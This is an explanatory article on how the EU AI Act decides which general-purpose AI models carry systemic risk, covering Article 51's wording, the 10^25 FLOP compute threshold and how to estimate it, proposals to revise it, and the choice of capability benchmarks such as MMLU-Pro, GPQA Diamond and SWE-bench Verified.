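# What counts as an "appropriate" tool or method for assessing general-purpose AI capabilities under the EU AI Act

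## What the law says and what it leaves open

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems, which are finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained networks that underlie many of these products, including chatbots, coding assistants and image generators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), supervises the companies that provide these models.

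Chapter V sets two tiers of obligations. All providers must produce some documentation, and providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" must do much more. A model belongs in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which must be evaluated with "appropriate" tools and methods. The Act doesn't define "appropriate" or name a test, but it does set one numerical threshold, 10^25 arithmetic operations used in training.

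### General-purpose models and the cost of the upper tier

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's official online copy of the Act, defines a general-purpose AI model in point 63 as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name.

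Because generality is hard to test directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an indicative criterion based on training compute and output type. A model meets it if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. That much compute is roughly what it takes to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on a large amount of data. A model that meets the criterion may still not be general-purpose, and one that misses it may still qualify. For example, a model trained on a broad range of text with 10^24 operations is very likely general-purpose, but a speech transcriber trained with the same number is not if it can only transcribe. A footnote adds that the Commission may use benchmarks to assess generality in the future.

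Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model is classified as having systemic risk. activeMind.legal's *Article 55* lists the additional duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and secure the model against theft and attack. The Commission interprets these duties as starting with the large pre-training run and continuing for as long as the model is in use. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its global annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*,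 and the Commission may also restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal.

### Compute, benchmarks and elicitation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in floating point operations (FLOP). A machine performing a quadrillion operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while ten thousand such machines would need about twelve days. *Recital 111*, the explanatory passage for the classification rules reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the count, as well as the main training run. A provider can estimate compute before training starts, without testing the model. The drawback is that two models with equal compute can differ in ability if one had better data or a better training method.

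A benchmark measures a model's output using a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule. For example, it might consist of 500 competition mathematics problems, each with one numerical answer, and the score would be the share of correct answers. Because all models get the same problems and are scored by the same rule, their scores can be compared, provided that the testers ran the models under similar conditions.

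A model's score depends heavily on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and other help that testers give a model so that it shows what it can do. Suppose testers give a model 500 problems, allow only a bare answer, and count 200 correct, or 40%. They then let the same model reason at length, run short programs and settle on the most frequent answer from ten attempts, and they count 350 correct, or 70%. Article 51, which governs classification, contains no rule for choosing between the two scores.

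### The classification rules in order

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The European Commission expects this level to change as models improve, so a result that put a model among the most advanced in one year may be ordinary two years later.

The comparison depends on identifying the "most advanced" models, but the definition provides no measurements or method for ranking them. "Recorded" implies that someone has written results down, but these could be the provider's own figures, an outside laboratory's or the Commission's, and each may come from a different degree of elicitation. The plural "models" suggests a leading group rather than a single leader, but the legislators did not specify how large that group is.

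Article 51(1)(a) places a model in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which must be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (European Commission, *Article 51*, consolidated official text). The word "including" makes benchmarks one example among others, so a regulator could also rely on expert testing or trials with human users. Nor is a benchmark automatically appropriate. Because the text covers "methodologies" as well as "tools", the requirement applies to how testers run a test as well as which test they choose. Article 51(1)(a) does not identify who does the evaluation.

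A model can also enter the tier under point (b) of the same paragraph if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the scientific panel (60 independent experts who advise the AI Office), that it has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those in point (a). The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Recital 111 gives examples, including the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools to which the model has access. The Commission can find some of this information in a provider's records, but somebody has to test for autonomy, so the choice of method matters under point (b) too, although the word "appropriate" appears only in point (a). Because an equivalent impact is enough, a very widely used model can enter the tier without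 matching the capabilities of the best models.

Article 51(2) contains the only test that a provider can apply by calculation alone. If cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes high-impact capabilities, and a provider who disagrees has to argue otherwise. Recital 111 calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 an "initial threshold" for later adjustment. The European Commission, in explaining its lower threshold of 10^23, calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, though the most suitable one at present. The 10^25 threshold is also fixed, while the definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the leading models. As developers use more compute to train those models, the threshold covers more models that no longer match them, unless someone raises it.

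Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2 and to "supplement benchmarks and indicators", when necessary, so that the thresholds reflect the state of the art. A delegated act is a Commission rule that changes or fills in non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can object to it. The drafting is untidy, because paragraph 1 contains no numerical threshold and neither paragraph lists a benchmark that the Commission could supplement. The Commission nevertheless reads the power broadly. In its guidelines, it treats the "tools and methodologies" of Article 51(1)(a) as matters for it to specify by delegated act, although Article 51(3) mentions only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators.

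Without a delegated act, a provider could be subject to all the duties of Article 55 and have no official measure for finding that out. For example, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold, might perform on a par with the best. On the European Commission's account, a model belongs in the upper tier as soon as it meets the condition in point (a), so this model would already be there. But without the act, only the 10^25 threshold, or a separate threshold for modified versions of models with high-impact capabilities, triggers the duty to notify the Commission.

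The Act comes closest to a quality standard for the tests in recital 111, which states that thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". Recitals create no duties of their own, though courts use them to interpret the articles that do. The standard is demanding because a test that predicts one of these three things may not predict the others. A mathematics benchmark may predict mathematical ability very well, breadth less well, and the danger of a large-scale cyberattack hardly at all. The legislators also acknowledged in the recital that the full range of a model's capabilities could become clearer only after it reaches the market or its users, so any evaluation before release is to that extent provisional.

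### Three evaluations under one word

The Act uses "evaluation" for three procedures with different purposes, and a method that suits one of them can be useless for another.

| | Classifying the model | The provider's own evaluation | The Commission's evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 51(1)(a) | Article 55(1)(a) | Article 92 |
| Question | Does the model match the most advanced models? | What systemic risks does the model carry, and how can the provider reduce them? | Does the provider comply, or what systemic risks does the model carry? |
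| Evaluator | Not specified | The provider | The AI Office, or independent experts whom the Commission appoints |
| Models covered | Any general-purpose model | Models with systemic risk | Any general-purpose model for compliance; models with systemic risk for risk investigations |
| Wording on method | "Appropriate technical tools and methodologies" | "Standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" | No standard; implementing acts are to set the arrangements |

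An exam of university questions in forty subjects can rank models, which is what classification needs. But a provider learns little from it about whether its model would help someone grow a pathogen, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires the provider to look for risks that serious. The article expressly includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A tester who finds a prompt that defeats a model's refusals learns something about its safeguards but little about its rank. Under the European Commission's guidelines, existing or planned safeguards are no ground for keeping a model out of the upper tier, so it would be odd to accept a low score as proof of low capability when the model had simply refused to answer.

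Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model on only two grounds: to check compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from a model already classified as posing them. The AI Office may request access through a programming interface or to the source code. Neither ground explicitly covers testing a model to decide whether it belongs in the systemic-risk category. The AI Office could plausibly argue that such testing is a compliance check, since a provider that wrongly leaves its model out of that category breaches its duties.

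### The 2026 amendments and the dates of application

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The European Parliament (2026) notes that the position it adopted in June corresponds to the final act. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reproduces that position, in which the amendments go from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The position rewrites the definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions on company size, but leaves points 63 and 64 unchanged. The Commission's consolidated texts of Articles 51 and 92, as at 27 July 2026, also show no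 amendment marks. The evidence that Annex XIII is unchanged is weaker. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes to the Act and none to that annex, but the list is incomplete, since it omits the new wording of Article 56(6).

That new wording deals with codes of practice, the voluntary documents providers can use to show that they meet their duties. The Commission still assesses whether a code is adequate, but it can no longer approve one by implementing act. According to recital 41 of the amending act, this is because codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The same guide also presents new AI Office powers, in Articles 75a to 75d, as aimed at providers of general-purpose models, but recital 33 of the Council of the European Union's text ties these powers to AI systems, the finished products. Article 92 remains the basis for evaluating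 the models themselves.

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, with special rules for models already on the market by then. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the AI Office received information from providers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them, which it plans to keep using as its first resort. It can now also demand access to a model and impose fines, so a disagreement over what counts as an appropriate test can have legal consequences.

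### What "appropriate" must at least mean

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Court usually interprets a provision by its wording, context and purpose. Read this way, "appropriate" is vague but still has some meaning.

An appropriate tool must at least be predictive. Under Article 51(1)(a), the tools serve to determine whether a model has high-impact capabilities, so a tool that cannot show this is not appropriate on any reading. Because the Act defines those capabilities by comparison between models, the tool must also separate the leading models from the rest. A benchmark cannot do this if nearly every recent model scores 95% or nearly every one scores zero, however well built it is. Recital 111 raises the standard from some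 predictive value to strong predictive value.

The definition also implies that a test must be current. If the bar moves with the best models, a pass mark set two years ago reflects models that are no longer the best. Article 51(3) supports this reading, since its delegated acts are meant to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art. But an older benchmark remains usable as long as it still distinguishes between the leading models and somebody keeps its reference scores up to date.

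The case for proportionality is weaker, because Article 51 does not mention cost. It rests on the general principle of EU law that measures should not go beyond what their aim requires, and on how the Commission has handled the related question of generality. There, the Commission wanted conditions that are "simple to check", to limit the burden on the many companies that must assess themselves, and it is looking for further criteria that smaller companies could apply with relative ease. Applied to classification, this approach supports a cheap screen for most models and more expensive testing for borderline ones. It does not support a cheap test that gives the wrong answer, because an error either burdens a provider with years of unnecessary duties or lets a model with the most advanced capabilities escape them.

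An appropriate test must also be open to checking. A provider may contest a classification, and the European Commission accepts that it must hear the provider, grant access to the file and give reasons before rejecting the provider's arguments. These safeguards would be of little use if the deciding score came from a procedure that nobody else could examine or repeat. The Commission likewise needs to be able to check a provider's score when it doubts the result. A record of the prompts, tools, number of attempts and scoring rule, available to both sides in confidence, would allow such checks without publishing the test questions, which lose their value once they leak into training data.

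Interpretation cannot settle the remaining questions. A model might equal the best in programming but trail them by a wide margin in everything else. It matches the capabilities "recorded in the most advanced" models if each skill is compared separately, but not if their capabilities are compared as a whole. Recital 111's emphasis on generality favours the second reading. The concern with systemic risk favours the first, because a single skill, such as breaking into computer networks, may be enough to do large-scale harm. The text also leaves open how strong a "strong" predictor must be, how far below the leader a model can be and still count as its match, and whether testers should measure the model alone or with the tools its users will give it. These are partly technical and partly political choices, and Article 51(3) leaves at least some of them to the Commission. As of 27 July 2026,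 the consolidated article still listed no benchmark, and its only figure was the original 10^25.

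## Estimating training compute

Training compute is the only measure for which the Act sets a number, so a provider can begin its assessment by calculating it. The arithmetic is easy, but deciding which operations to count is harder. The annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines covers both. It describes two methods, but providers may use any method as long as they judge the result to be accurate within 30%.

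### Counting from hardware and from architecture

The hardware-based approach starts from the machines. A provider multiplies the number of chips (N) by the seconds they ran (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the share of that speed they achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

One of the European Commission's examples is an image generator whose training took 200,000 chip-hours, or 720 million chip-seconds. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

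Utilisation is the hardest factor for an outsider to estimate, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), gives a usual range of 20% to 60% for language models. A provider can read the figure from its own logs, but an outsider's guess could be wrong by a factor of three.

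The architecture-based approach starts from the model. For a standard language model, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which produces a prediction, uses roughly two, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, uses about four. The formula leaves out some work that grows with the length of the text, which matters only if most of the training uses very long documents.

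Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and the usual figure for its training data is 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues give the same total. Their more detailed calculation, which accounts for text length, gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The hardware figures are also plausible. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, training would take about 67 days, within the two to four months typical for such runs. The model's training compute is nearly four times the threshold, so no reasonable correction would bring it below.

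DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, needs one adjustment. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only some parts of the network work on any given token, and only the active parameters should enter the formula. With the commonly reported figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Counting only active parameters gives a third of the threshold. This adjustment can decide whether a model crosses it, because with 14.8 trillion training tokens, any parameter count above about 113 billion gives more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission defines P as the total number of parameters, but offers the formula that uses it only for some dense models, in which every parameter is always active. For other models, providers can use the Commission's more general formula, which multiplies the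 number of passes by the operations in each pass and so leaves out the inactive parts.

Both estimates cover only the main training run. The two methods generally agree less closely than they do for Llama. Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than the Commission's 30% margin. If one method gives 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, only the second puts the model above the threshold. They therefore propose that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, which here is about 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission asks for only one estimate, so a provider near the threshold has some room to choose the method that suits it, though it must document its assumptions and uncertainties.

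### What goes into the total

The European Commission counts training compute in two ways. For the 10^23 criterion, which indicates whether a model is general-purpose, it counts only compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, providers should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples but no complete list, because training methods change too quickly. Its choices differ in places from what the JRC's external experts proposed.

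| Activity | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Need not count | Does not count |
| Merging separately trained models | Training of the combined weights counts | Shared base counts once; each model's further training counts |
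| Building a mixture of experts from existing models | Training of the existing weights counts | Only the largest constituent counts |
| Training the teacher model used in distillation | Need not count | Does not count if the teacher stays fixed |
| Failed or exploratory experiments | Need not count | Does not count |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate all 100, since the provider needed them all to find the ten. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable data, partly because rejection rates vary so much that there is no standard amount of compute per finished sample. They concede that recital 111 supports counting it, since the recital lists synthetic data generation among the activities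 to include. The Commission's rule fits the recital better, though it has the odd result that the compute used to generate a dataset can count if the dataset is private but not if it is publicly accessible.

The annex does not mention reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a reward. The general rule still covers it. The updates to the parameters clearly count, and the better reading is that the attempts do too, since they contribute to the model's capabilities and resemble private synthetic data. Leaving them out could omit most of the compute. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues estimate that generating a move took 5.4 × 10^13 operations, over 500 times the 10^11 needed to train on it. They count both, because the moves depended on what the program could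 do at the time and would have had little value for training another one. The Commission does exclude the training of reward models, which are separate models that score the attempts.

The compute estimate for a merged model can depend heavily on the counting rule. If a developer builds a mixture of experts from ten existing models, each trained with 10^25 operations, the sum is 10^26. Erben and colleagues would record 10^25, because combining models adds less ability than the sum suggests. They admit that a developer could exploit this rule by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones. The European Commission prevents this by including the compute used to produce any weights that a model incorporates.

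Distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained on the outputs of a large "teacher", leaves another gap. The compute used to train the teacher need not count toward the student's total, so the student can gain part of the teacher's ability while its recorded compute remains small.

### Margins, timing and modified models

The 30% margin applies to the provider's reported estimate. A reported 9 × 10^24 operations could mean a true total anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the annex has no special rule for estimates whose range includes the threshold. The European Commission expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute use throughout the model's life. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, so a provider can't reduce its total by switching to faster, lower-precision number formats.

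Providers should make their first estimate before the large pre-training run begins. If it exceeds the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks and report the estimate to two significant digits, with the method they used. Erben and colleagues think estimating this early is feasible, since developers usually commit their chips and settle the model's design between a few days and two weeks before training starts. They are less confident about continuously updated models, because no single run marks when the total compute becomes foreseeable.

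The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. If the original model is in the systemic-risk tier, the Commission presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities and expects the modifier to notify it. These rules are the Commission's interpretation, since the Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider.

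The Commission chose a relative test because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. A modifier that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This creates an anomaly, because a company that uses 5 × 10^24 operations to modify a Llama-sized model falls under the rule only if it can't find out the original compute. The Commission says few modifications currently reach either level and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

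### The case for compute

Compute is attractive mainly because a provider can estimate it before there is a model to test. The estimate is also easy to produce, since any company that spends millions on chips will already track how it uses them. Compute also reflects cost, so the duties fall mostly on companies that can afford them. Erben and colleagues equate 10^25 FLOP with roughly $7 million of training cost. They considered a threshold in money instead, but computing gets about 1.35 times cheaper per year, and regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments.

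Compute also broadly tracks capability. The study reproduces data on 231 language models in which larger training runs led to better prediction of the next token, which is what developers train these models to do. Compute also predicts average performance across many tasks to some extent, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. It therefore only partly serves the Act's purposes, because average performance can indicate generality, but systemic risk may depend on one dangerous skill.

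Compute is harder to dispute than a test score, though a provider could still lie about it. Regulators can compare the hardware estimate with the architecture estimate, and both with the energy used in training. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. They acknowledge that such comparisons can't detect a provider that falsifies all its figures consistently. Regulators would need access to the hardware or data from cloud companies to detect that, and most of the data centres are outside the EU.

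### The case against compute

The most basic objection to a fixed compute threshold is that the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling as developers find better training methods and data. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% correctly. Erben and colleagues cite later work in which a model with 1.3 billion parameters rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on high-quality synthetic data, which added about 2% to its original training compute. However, the small models seem to lack larger models' ability to reason across subjects, so the result weakens the case for compute as a measure of particular skills more than as a measure of generality.

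The yearly rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain, especially for the largest models, where controlled experiments are too expensive. Erben and colleagues judge that efficiency has grown more slowly than compute, which grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that took 10^25 operations in 2023 would take about 1.3 × 10^24 in 2026. If efficiency quadrupled every year, it would take about 1.6 × 10^23, barely above the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

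Compute spent after pre-training is a different problem because small amounts can have large effects. Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, was trained in one stage on pairs of better and worse answers. By the study's estimate, this stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. That gain is modest, but the study warns that such techniques can improve specific abilities much more, including ones that matter for systemic risk. Post-training also does not always use so little compute. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, used about 20% of its training compute on post-training, a share the study says its authors would not have predicted a year earlier.

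A model can also perform better if it uses more compute when answering, for example by reasoning at length or choosing the best of many attempts. This compute doesn't count toward the training total unless the developer uses the same techniques during training. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a threshold aimed at developers because it is used downstream. That argument is unconvincing when the developer itself sells the model with long reasoning switched on.

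There is also a legal objection. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that the Act began with a technologically neutral definition of AI systems and that "unidimensional" compute thresholds departed significantly from this approach. The point has some force, since a threshold measured in operations gives developers a reason to use fewer operations, whether or not this produces safer models. Developers already have a strong financial reason to reduce compute, so the law's own effect is hard to isolate.

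Defenders of the thresholds reply that compute is a first filter and doesn't have to be right every time. Erben and colleagues make this argument against Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who wrote in 2024 that the link between compute and capability was becoming unpredictable and that the thresholds lacked a scientific justification. If a small model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can designate it under Article 51(1)(b), and the provider of a large but unremarkable model can contest the presumption. This argument is largely sound, but missed models are harder to correct than wrongly included ones, because providers have good reason to contest an unfair classification and little reason to report a capable model that falls below the threshold. The Commission or its scientific panel must then find that model by other means, which requires capability tests. Erben and colleagues also note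 that the filter would fail if developers stopped training larger base models and improved existing ones with little extra compute, since capabilities could then rise while total training compute hardly changed. They saw no sign of this in 2025.

### The proposal to raise the threshold

The JRC study is one of six reports from a pool of 15 outside experts who worked with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025. The European Commission said in October 2025 that the pool's work had informed its guidelines, but the reports do not represent the Commission's position.

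Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced. Under their proposal, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. They also forecast how many models would exceed 10^25 on three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates range from 25 to 2,007. This range is of little use for deciding how many evaluators to hire, though even the low end exceeds the 10 to 20 models they want covered.

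They recognise arguments for both lowering and raising the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make dangerous abilities available for less compute. Growth in the largest training runs, society's adaptation to older models and regulators' limited capacity are reasons to raise it. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities also favours raising it, because the definition moves with the leading models. Regulators' capacity is a weaker legal argument, since Article 51(3) requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art and does not mention its workload.

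A single increase would soon be outdated. If compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold of 10^25 in 2023 would have had to rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 by 2026 to keep pace. The study considers tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for instance at a tenth of its size, but this would make planning difficult and give leading companies a reason to time their disclosures. It suggests two reviews a year instead, and leans towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. It also proposes that regulators publish projected ranges, so that the rules don't change unexpectedly for developers during a training run.

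### The threshold review

Governments had begun to press for a different threshold before the study appeared. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025 and preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider simplification of digital law. It can change the threshold by delegated act without reopening the Act.

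In February 2026, the review appeared on a list of the Commission's priorities for the year. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes the list, based on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. An act on enforcement procedure came first. The Commission had "de-prioritised" work on the criteria for systemic risk, although it was unclear whether that ruled out adoption in 2026. If the criteria are delayed, classification will depend more on the compute threshold in the meantime, so an outdated threshold would do more harm.

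Although an update was on the list, the Commission had still not committed to one by 9 April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He wrote that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the following months, far fewer than the highest forecasts but still a lot of work for one office. The July amendments did not change the threshold and, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes, did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission's enforcement powers therefore took effect in August with the threshold unchanged and no public commitment to a new figure or a date for one.

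## Choosing benchmarks that measure capability

A compute estimate can't show whether a model trained below the threshold matches the best models, or whether one trained above it lags behind them. That requires testing the model, and the Commission has not named any benchmarks. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) make the most concrete proposal in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another of the JRC's external studies. They suggest running a model on a small "basket" of benchmarks, combining the scores into one number and comparing it with a reference model's score. They leave open whether this would be a suitable tool under Article 51, but their criteria for choosing benchmarks are the closest so far to a working definition of a suitable benchmark.

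### The selection criteria

A benchmark should be generally accepted. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest indicators such as more than 100 citations or regular use in AI companies' own comparisons of leading models. They admit that these indicators are arbitrary and open to cherry-picking, so they would leave the final decision to whoever selects the benchmarks. Older benchmarks also tend to be more popular. When they counted citations for four of their proposed tests in July 2025, HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, had by far the most (5,561), and it was also the test on which the best models had the least room to improve.

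A benchmark must also contribute to generality, either because it measures broad ability or because it covers a skill missing from the rest of the basket. A narrow coding test can qualify for the second reason, but a third mathematics test probably would not.

A benchmark is unsuitable once it is saturated, meaning that the leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. The proposed threshold is reached when the three most capable models are within 1 percentage point of the natural ceiling, which for most tests means scores of 99% or more. Wrong answer keys can make the real ceiling lower, and the proposal would let the regulator lower it.

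Providers may have to assess their own models, so every question must be publicly available and in a format that developers commonly use. But public questions end up in training data, so Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the authority could keep hidden test sets as a check. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 70% on hidden ones of equal difficulty, it has probably learned the public ones.

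Finally, the test must not take too much money or time to run. As a rule of thumb, it should cost no more than $1,000 to run on a comparable model through a public interface, and one skilled person should be able to set it up and run it within three days. If a benchmark exceeds either limit, the authority would use a fixed subset of its questions.

The paper mentions in passing that benchmarks should measure "capabilities that we care about", but none of its formal criteria requires evidence that a benchmark does so. A badly built test could still meet criteria such as being popular, unsaturated, public and cheap.

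### The six proposed tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose six tests. They tried out the approach on 33 models in early 2025, using only the four question-and-answer tests.

| Test | What the model does | Best score in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answers multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options each | 81.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | Answers graduate-level science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 71.7% |
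| MATH level 5 | Solves competition mathematics problems from the hardest of five levels | 95.2% |
| HumanEval | Writes short Python functions, which must pass automatic tests | 97.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (subset) | Repairs real faults in open-source software | Not run |
| MLE-Bench (Lite version) | Builds and trains machine-learning models for past data-science competitions | Not run |

MMLU-Pro was chosen over the older and better-known MMLU because MMLU has errors in its answer key and only four options per question. MMLU-Pro has ten, so a model that guesses gets 10% instead of 25%. SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench are included to test agents, which are models that work through many steps with software tools. Running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified would cost too much, so a subset of 50 is proposed.

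They already had doubts about two of the six benchmarks. MMLU-Pro might be almost saturated, although they thought that the highest scores came from elaborate prompting and that a plain test would still leave models room to improve. HumanEval had plausibly stopped distinguishing between the leading models by May 2025.

### The basket in 2026

Those doubts were justified, because HumanEval and MMLU-Pro are now near their ceilings, and so is GPQA Diamond, the hardest of the four question-and-answer tests in 2025. GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 96% on GPQA Diamond, according to OpenAI's results table. Yet it is unclear whether the saturation rule would remove any of the three.

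HumanEval has 164 problems, so the best score in the trial, 97.0%, means a model solved 159 of them. The test would count as saturated only if three models each solved at least 163. Under the rule, HumanEval was still usable when its own proponents thought it had plausibly stopped being useful.

A score of 96% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions means about eight wrong answers, but the rule allows only one. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn that some of the questions may be unanswerable or have the wrong answer key. If five are faulty, a model that answers every sound question correctly scores about 97.5%, and the test never counts as saturated unless the regulator lowers the ceiling. Small differences between high scores can also be due to chance. At 96%, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a two-point gap between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

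MMLU-Pro has the same problem with answer keys. MATH level 5 already had little room left for improvement in the trial, though only the best model scored above 90%. The study gives no scores for MLE-Bench, so the rule can't be applied until someone runs the Lite version on several leading models under the same conditions.

SWE-bench Verified failed in a different way. OpenAI, which had released this version of the benchmark in 2024, published an audit on 23 February 2026 and said that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder report that OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems, those that models often failed to solve. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, which tracks benchmark results, has rated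 the benchmark "Flawed" since 3 September 2026.

The audit figures imply about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole set. If the tests for those problems rejected every correct solution except the published repair, a model that had never seen the problems could reach at most about 84%. A model that had memorised the repairs could score higher, so differences between top scores might reflect memorisation. The saturation rule can't detect this, because it depends only on how close the scores are to the ceiling. The rule also suits the proposed subset poorly. Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so the subset would count as saturated only if three models solved every task.

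The rule can also be too strict. Classification depends on telling apart the models just above and just below the line, which may not fall among the top three. Suppose the three leaders score 99.5% on a test, the weakest model that still counts as "most advanced" scores 88%, and the next model down scores 75%. The test separates the models on either side of the line, which is what Article 51 needs, but the rule would reject it. A better rule would require that the test separate models near the reference score by more than chance, and that someone has checked a sample of the questions that the best models get wrong. The second requirement takes more work, but OpenAI's audit shows how much it can reveal.

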